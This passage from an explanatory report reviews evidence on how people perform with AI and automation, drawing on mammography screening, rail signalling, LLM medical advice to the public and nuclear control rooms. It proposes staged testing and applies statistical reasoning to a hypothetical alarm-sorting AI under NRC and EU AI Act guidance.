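MASAI tested a different product from the one that disappointed American clinics, and it also changed the procedure, so the contrast between the two generations of software does not show that laboratory studies have become more trustworthy. The older software marked images for a radiologist who, in the United States, usually read alone. The newer AI also determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram and gave them a risk score in advance. It marked only mammograms with intermediate or high scores, about three in ten, which should have left radiologists fewer false marks to dismiss.

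Hernström and colleagues intended the score to influence radiologists. The score takes advantage of the effect of rarity described earlier, because a low score should discourage false alarms and a high score should make radiologists less likely to miss a cancer.

How radiologists use the AI seems to matter a great deal. Hernström and colleagues cite two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which AI raised detection by only 4% to 5%. In the Swedish study, the AI sent suspicious cases to a joint meeting of two radiologists and did not guide the first reading. The products also differed, so we cannot tell from these studies how much of the difference in detection came from the software and how much from the way people used it. A trial could isolate the effect of use by giving some radiologists the new AI's marks alone, others its scores alone, and others both.

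### Rail signallers with three degrees of automation

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested whether findings from laboratory tasks with novices held for experts. Six signallers from a large London signal box used a training simulator of the area they controlled every day. In the manual condition, they set the route of every train. In the medium condition, trains followed preset paths unless the signaller intervened. In the high condition, software chose routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. Each session lasted 30 minutes, and halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station.

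| | Manual | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure (scale of 1 to 9) | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Performance against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |

Several laboratory findings held. Workload fell as automation increased, and both automated versions gave better performance than manual control. The closure also raised workload most under high automation, by 1.9 points compared with about 1.1 in the other conditions. Researchers call automation "clumsy" if it helps most when the work is easy. Here automation still helped after the closure, but less than before it.

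Six signallers were enough to detect the large effects, partly because each worked in all three conditions, but too few to compare medium and high automation precisely. If a signaller's scores in those two conditions are unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point difference between them runs from about 3 points worse with high automation to 9 points better. Balfe and colleagues conclude that high automation offers less advantage over medium automation than its cost and complexity might suggest. Their workload figures do not support this conclusion, and their performance figures are too imprecise to establish it.

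The study took place in a training simulator, although the researchers describe it as "empirical field validation". Their earlier research among working signallers was less favourable. Those signallers suggested that automation may have increased their mental workload and that it did not reduce workload when trains were disrupted. The simulated disruption may have been too easy, because real disruptions often involve a lot of communication and applying special rules. The researchers limited communication because it could have masked the effect of automation on workload, and they avoided the special rules because of ethical concerns about the consequences if a signaller misapplied them.

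The study also provides little evidence about the lumberjack prediction. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, because they knew of no validated measure for signalling. They could not separate performance before the closure from performance after it, or measure how often the software chose badly.

Signallers can place electronic reminders on the display to stop trains from entering a section of track. The reminders are meant as safety devices, but signallers in the study used them far more under high automation, to stop the software from making choices they did not want. A study with students would probably have measured how people work with the software as designed and missed how experts had learned to control it.

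### Medical advice for the public

Researchers often test language models on exam questions or written cases, without human participants. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) checked how well such tests predict what happens when people use the models. About 1,300 adults in Britain read descriptions of medical problems, then said what might be wrong and what they would do about it, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

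| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model | About 61% | About 57% |
| Real users with a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |

People using a model chose the right level of care no more often than the control group. They named a relevant condition less often than the control group, which did so in 47% of cases.

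The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, compared with 95% of cases when they received the full description. Participants often left out important details. About half of the relevant suggestions did not appear in participants' final answers, partly because the models also suggested wrong conditions and participants could not tell which to believe.

The simulated users were language models playing the patient. Developers have an obvious reason to use them, since they are cheap and can run without breaks. But they did much better than real people, and their results poorly predicted which cases real people would find difficult. A simulated patient probably describes symptoms completely and picks out the important part of a reply, which the real participants failed to do.

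This experiment differs from real life because the participants were not ill. Someone in pain might describe the problem better than someone summarising a paragraph, or might be too frightened to read the reply carefully. The models date from 2024 and newer ones are far more capable, so the percentages are out of date. A model that asks about missing symptoms might close much of the gap, but this would need to be tested with people, because the gap appeared even though these models scored 95% when tested alone.

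### Which predictions carried over

| Case | Earlier evidence | Later result | Explanation the data support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older detection software | It marked 77% of overlooked cancers | No clear gain in detection in routine use | The early figure measured marks, not recalls |
| MASAI | Retrospective tests suggested that AI could reduce missed cancers | 29% more cancers found, few extra false positives | The software and the new procedure together |
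| Rail signalling | Automation reduced workload in laboratory tasks | Same direction with experts in a simulator | A large effect that does not depend on catching rare errors |
| Medical advice | Models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases | People with models did so in about a third | Users left out details and overlooked good suggestions |

In the two clear disappointments, the machine was first tested alone. Both tests were probably accurate, but those who relied on them assumed that people would make full use of the machine's output. Lack of expertise cannot fully explain the disappointments, because radiologists failed to benefit from the older software just as laypeople failed to benefit from the language models.

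The causes are much better documented in the medical case, because the researchers kept the conversations and could see at which step information was lost. Nobody has comparable records of what hundreds of American radiologists did with each mark. They may have ignored true marks, or relied on the software and searched less carefully where it marked nothing. Either habit could leave sensitivity unchanged, but the remedy for the first is fewer false marks, and the remedy for the second is hiding the marks until the radiologist has finished reading.

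The successes are harder to interpret. In the rail study, automation did most of the routing, so its benefit did not depend on signallers noticing a rare error. The benefit in MASAI did depend on radiologists' judgement, but the evidence comes from only one product and 16 radiologists. The trial also ended too soon to show whether radiologists' unaided reading declines, as the Polish endoscopists' unaided performance appeared to. The nuclear simulator experiments were inconclusive, since eight crews were too few to rule out the predicted harm.

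## Deciding what a body of studies can support before deployment

An AI system proposed for a control room may come with several studies, such as an experiment with students, a test of the model on old data and a few sessions with professionals. A good way to combine them is to break the claim made for the system into conditions that must all hold, then look for a study that tests each one. For an AI adviser to make a plant safer, it must be right often enough on that plant's data, crews must use its good advice and reject the bad, and both must still be true after months of use. Counting the favourable studies is a poor way to combine them because they test different things. Five experiments in which students work faster, for example, provide no evidence about whether crews notice the AI's errors.

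### Four stages of testing

Developers can test these steps in four stages, beginning with the cheapest and least dangerous.

| Stage | What a good result can rule out | What it leaves open | What sends the developer back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap studies: replayed data, students, a few operators talking through a prototype | Frequent errors by the AI, displays that confuse almost everyone | How working crews respond | The AI misses faults that the old system catches, or people misread the display |
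| Simulator tests with working crews | Large harms in the scenarios tested | Small or rare harms, effects of long use | A crew follows wrong advice into danger, or performance falls below a preset limit |
| Shadow trial: the AI runs on live data but nobody acts on its output | Frequent errors under current conditions | Everything about how people respond | More errors than on replayed data, or output that arrives late |
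| Monitored use by a few crews | Frequent harm in ordinary work | Harms too rare to appear in the period | Results reach a preset stopping condition |

The first stage is for finding hazards and comparing designs. Students are suitable participants when the task needs no knowledge of the plant. Replaying stored data can show in a day how the AI would have handled several years of events. A good result at this stage justifies using crews' time, but not installing the AI.

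Simulator tests should concentrate on scenarios in which an error by the AI would be dangerous, including errors found in the replayed data. A plant can quickly run out of eligible crews, because the NRC advises applicants to exclude people who took part in earlier evaluations. If a plant with six crews uses two in a pilot, it has four left for the final test and any retest. Developers should therefore test with students, former operators and instructors first to find the obvious problems.

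A shadow trial can reveal problems that old data cannot, such as sensors that drop out or equipment the plant has replaced since the data were recorded. It can run alongside the simulator tests and provide real AI errors to use in them. The crew should not see the AI's output, because they would no longer be working unaided if they glanced at its suggestions. The NRC warns that staff may use an inactive display by accident if it stands beside working ones.

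Monitored use should start with a few crews, who keep the old display within reach, although two displays add clutter and may show different values for the same reading. Someone outside the crew has to check the logs, since a crew cannot report an alarm it never noticed. The plant should also watch for changes in behaviour that could precede harm, such as crews no longer opening the full alarm list. It should measure crews' unaided performance beforehand so that it can detect a decline like the one that appeared to occur among the Polish endoscopists.

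After an update, the AI goes back to the replayed data, and to the simulator if it now makes different kinds of error.

### What existing guidance requires

Four sets of rules or guidelines cover parts of this procedure. All call for evidence about people, but none specifies how much is enough.

| Guidance | Where it applies | Evidence about people | Amount required |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUREG-0711 (NRC) | New and modified nuclear control rooms | Simulator tests with representative operators | No minimum number of crews; the applicant proposes pass marks |
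| DECIDE-AI | First small-scale use with real patients | A report on users, errors and disagreements with the AI | No sample size or performance threshold |
| 2026 principles for AI trials | Randomised trials of AI's effect on people | An effect with its confidence interval | p below 0.005 for new claims; no minimum sample |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | People must be able to oversee the system effectively | Thresholds set in advance, with no figures given |

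NUREG-0711 is the most demanding on human performance. This guidance for NRC reviewers dates from 2012, but the agency's latest guidelines on control room displays, by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026), still name it as the source of detailed review procedures. Participants should be people like those who will use the design, for example licensed operators rather than trainers or engineers, and the applicant may not pick its best crews. Participants practise on scenarios other than the test ones until their performance stops improving. The applicant sets pass marks for each scenario and must resolve any failure before the NRC accepts the design.

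The pass marks can come from engineering analysis, an existing system, a range of earlier systems or expert judgement. The NRC expects applicants to document the "statistical and logical bases" for their conclusion, and to leave a margin because real performance may be "slightly more variable" than performance in the test. "Slightly" is optimistic when few crews are tested, because even if eight crews are tested on a scenario and all pass, the 95% upper bound on the share of crews that would fail it is 31%.

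DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a checklist for reporting studies, with 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers report how they decided on the number of clinicians, how often clinicians departed from the AI's recommendation and why, and how performance changed with practice. A comparison group is optional because early studies are usually too small to measure effectiveness. Researchers who did not study the learning curve can satisfy that item by saying so and explaining why. A completed checklist therefore doesn't show that a study is good, as its developers point out. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a review that found six eligible studies among 5,987 records, nevertheless used it to assess study quality.

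*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is the only one of the four that sets a numerical threshold, a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's impact. At 80% power, a study needs about 70% more participants to meet that threshold than to meet the usual 0.05. The stricter standard is sensible for claimed benefits, but applying it to a suspected harm is dangerous because a plant that waited for such strong evidence would keep using a harmful system for longer. The guidelines are voluntary, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

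Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, override their output and stop them. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to this article. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" but leaves the figures to the provider. Article 14 seems better read as requiring more than a stop button, a warning and a training course, although a provider might argue that these are enough. Whether people can oversee a system "effectively" depends on what they do when it is wrong, and only a test with people can show that.

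These duties do not apply yet. The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under them, the high-risk requirements start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most systems put on the market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly.

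Software that can hide an urgent alarm should be validated under the US NRC's guidance and treated as a safety component under EU law. The NRC expects a validation when a modification may change the demands of a task, and the EU counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor could still argue that software that reorders a list of alarms needs less scrutiny, because the NRC may not require a full simulator validation for minor changes to operators' tasks, and the EU does not count AI used only for non-safety aspects of "user assistance" as a safety component.

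Regulators could require applicants to state the largest harm they would accept and show that their data rule out anything worse. They have good reason not to prescribe a fixed number of crews, because the right number depends on the claim a study is meant to support.

### A hypothetical case: 24 students and an alarm-sorting AI

Suppose a plant wants to buy an AI that moves the alarms it rates most urgent to the top of the list. The vendor has tested it on 24 students, who each spent an hour with the AI and an hour with the ordinary list, in random order. Their average response time was 30 seconds with the ordinary list and 24 seconds with the AI, a 20% reduction. The time saved had a standard deviation of 10 seconds across students. The AI ranked every urgent alarm correctly during the experiment.

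The 95% confidence interval for the time saved is about 2 to 10 seconds, or 6% to 34%. The p-value is about 0.007, which is below the usual threshold but above the one in the 2026 principles.

| Claim | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can help novices respond faster | Yes, for these alarms and one hour of use | Each student worked under both conditions in random order |
| It saves novices 20% | Only as a rough estimate | The interval runs from 6% to 34% |
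| It will save licensed crews time | No, though it is worth testing | Crews may already know which alarms to handle first |
| It reduces workload | No | The vendor measured only speed |
| Crews will notice when it ranks an alarm wrongly | No | No student met such an error |
| The plant will be at least as safe with it | No | This depends on the unproven claims about crews and errors |

Even the estimate for novices may be too high. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the original studies did. If that held here, a repeat study would find an effect of less than 3 seconds for students, instead of 6.

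The workload claim lacks data, and there is also evidence against it. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared two degrees of automation in simulated reactor emergencies. The higher degree sped up responses in some conditions, but it did not consistently reduce workload and sometimes increased it.

The next study should be a simulator test with licensed crews in which the AI gets something wrong. Before it starts, engineers should run the AI on the plant's stored alarms to find its real errors. The most serious error is to bury an urgent alarm, meaning to rank it so low that it drops off the first screen. The results of the two tests can then be combined:

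**missed urgent alarms per year = urgent alarms per year × share the AI buries × share of buried alarms that crews miss**

Suppose the plant has 40 urgent alarms a year and ten years of records. The AI buries 2 of those 400 alarms, or 0.5%, with a 95% upper bound of 1.6%.

Twelve crews from several plants then use the simulator. Each handles some bursts of alarms with the AI and some with the old list, which can also bury an urgent alarm when dozens arrive at once. In the last burst with the AI, researchers bury an urgent alarm in the position the AI actually gave a similar alarm in the records. They measure both how quickly the crew responds to each alarm and how long it takes to act correctly. If any crew misses the buried alarm, the developer should find out why and change the design before going further.

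If all twelve crews find it in time, the upper bound on the share of crews that would miss it is 22%. With both upper bounds, the formula gives 40 × 0.016 × 0.22, or about 0.14 missed alarms a year, which is one every seven years. If the plant will accept no more than one every twenty years, even this perfect result is not good enough. To meet that limit by testing more crews, the study would need about 37 crews in total, with no misses.

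It would be cheaper to change the design. The developer could program a fixed rule that keeps any alarm the plant already classes as urgent on the first screen, whatever the AI recommends. The simulator test could then concentrate on the remaining danger, which would come from alarms that are urgent only in certain circumstances. The Act similarly requires providers to try first to remove or reduce a risk through design.

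The plant's records probably include no major accident, so engineers should also run the AI on alarms from simulated ones.

A six-month shadow trial would include only about 20 urgent alarms. Even if the AI buried none of them, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of buried urgent alarms at about 15%. The trial would still be worth running, because thousands of routine alarms would show whether the AI works on live data.

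For monitored use, the plant could agree to switch the AI off and investigate as soon as it buries an urgent alarm, whether or not the crew notices. In a year with 40 urgent alarms, this rule has an 18% chance of stopping an AI that buries one in 200 and an 87% chance of stopping an AI that buries one in 20. The rule would probably stop a much worse system within a year, with a modest risk of interrupting an acceptable one.

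### Does testing delay useful systems?

Testing a useful AI delays its deployment, and people can come to harm in the meantime. For example, a clinic that delays adopting an AI as good as the one in the Swedish breast screening trial will find some cancers later than it could have. Regulators have taken the demands of compliance seriously. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements after technical standards arrived late and the burden on companies proved heavier than expected. In the United States, the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, a document on the new licensing rule for advanced reactors, describes guidance that focuses human factors reviews on the features that matter most for safety. HFES, the professional society for human factors researchers, wants the NRC to at least maintain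 its current human factors rules.

Reviewers can follow the staged procedure and still focus on the greatest risks. An AI that drafts shift reports may need only the cheap studies and some monitoring, while one that can hide an alarm needs all four stages.

The strongest reply to the objection is that staged use gives some people the benefit early and exposes fewer to a possible harm. Suppose ten plants want the alarm-sorting AI, and a one-year trial at one plant would show whether it helps. By waiting, the other nine lose a year of benefit if the AI is good and avoid a year of harm if it is bad. If the harm would be ten times as large as the benefit, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. If they would be equally large, waiting is worthwhile only when harm is more likely than benefit. The objection is therefore right about some systems, particularly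 those whose errors are minor and easy to reverse.

One plant often won't provide enough evidence in a year, because rare errors may not appear among 40 urgent alarms. Ten plants would have 400, so utilities could pool their records and expand use in steps, with each step depending on the results so far. This approach would not catch an error that occurs only in a severe accident, so the simulator tests have to come first.

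European law already lets developers test many high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market, and the 2026 amendments extend this to more products. For some other products, including machinery, national governments may now allow such tests under a plan agreed with the authorities.

Staged use limits harm only if the plant can still go back to running without the AI. A utility that removes an operator from each shift as soon as it installs the AI may have too few people to run the plant safely if a stopping condition is met and the AI has to be switched off. Staffing should stay the same during monitored use, and crews should keep practising with the old list.
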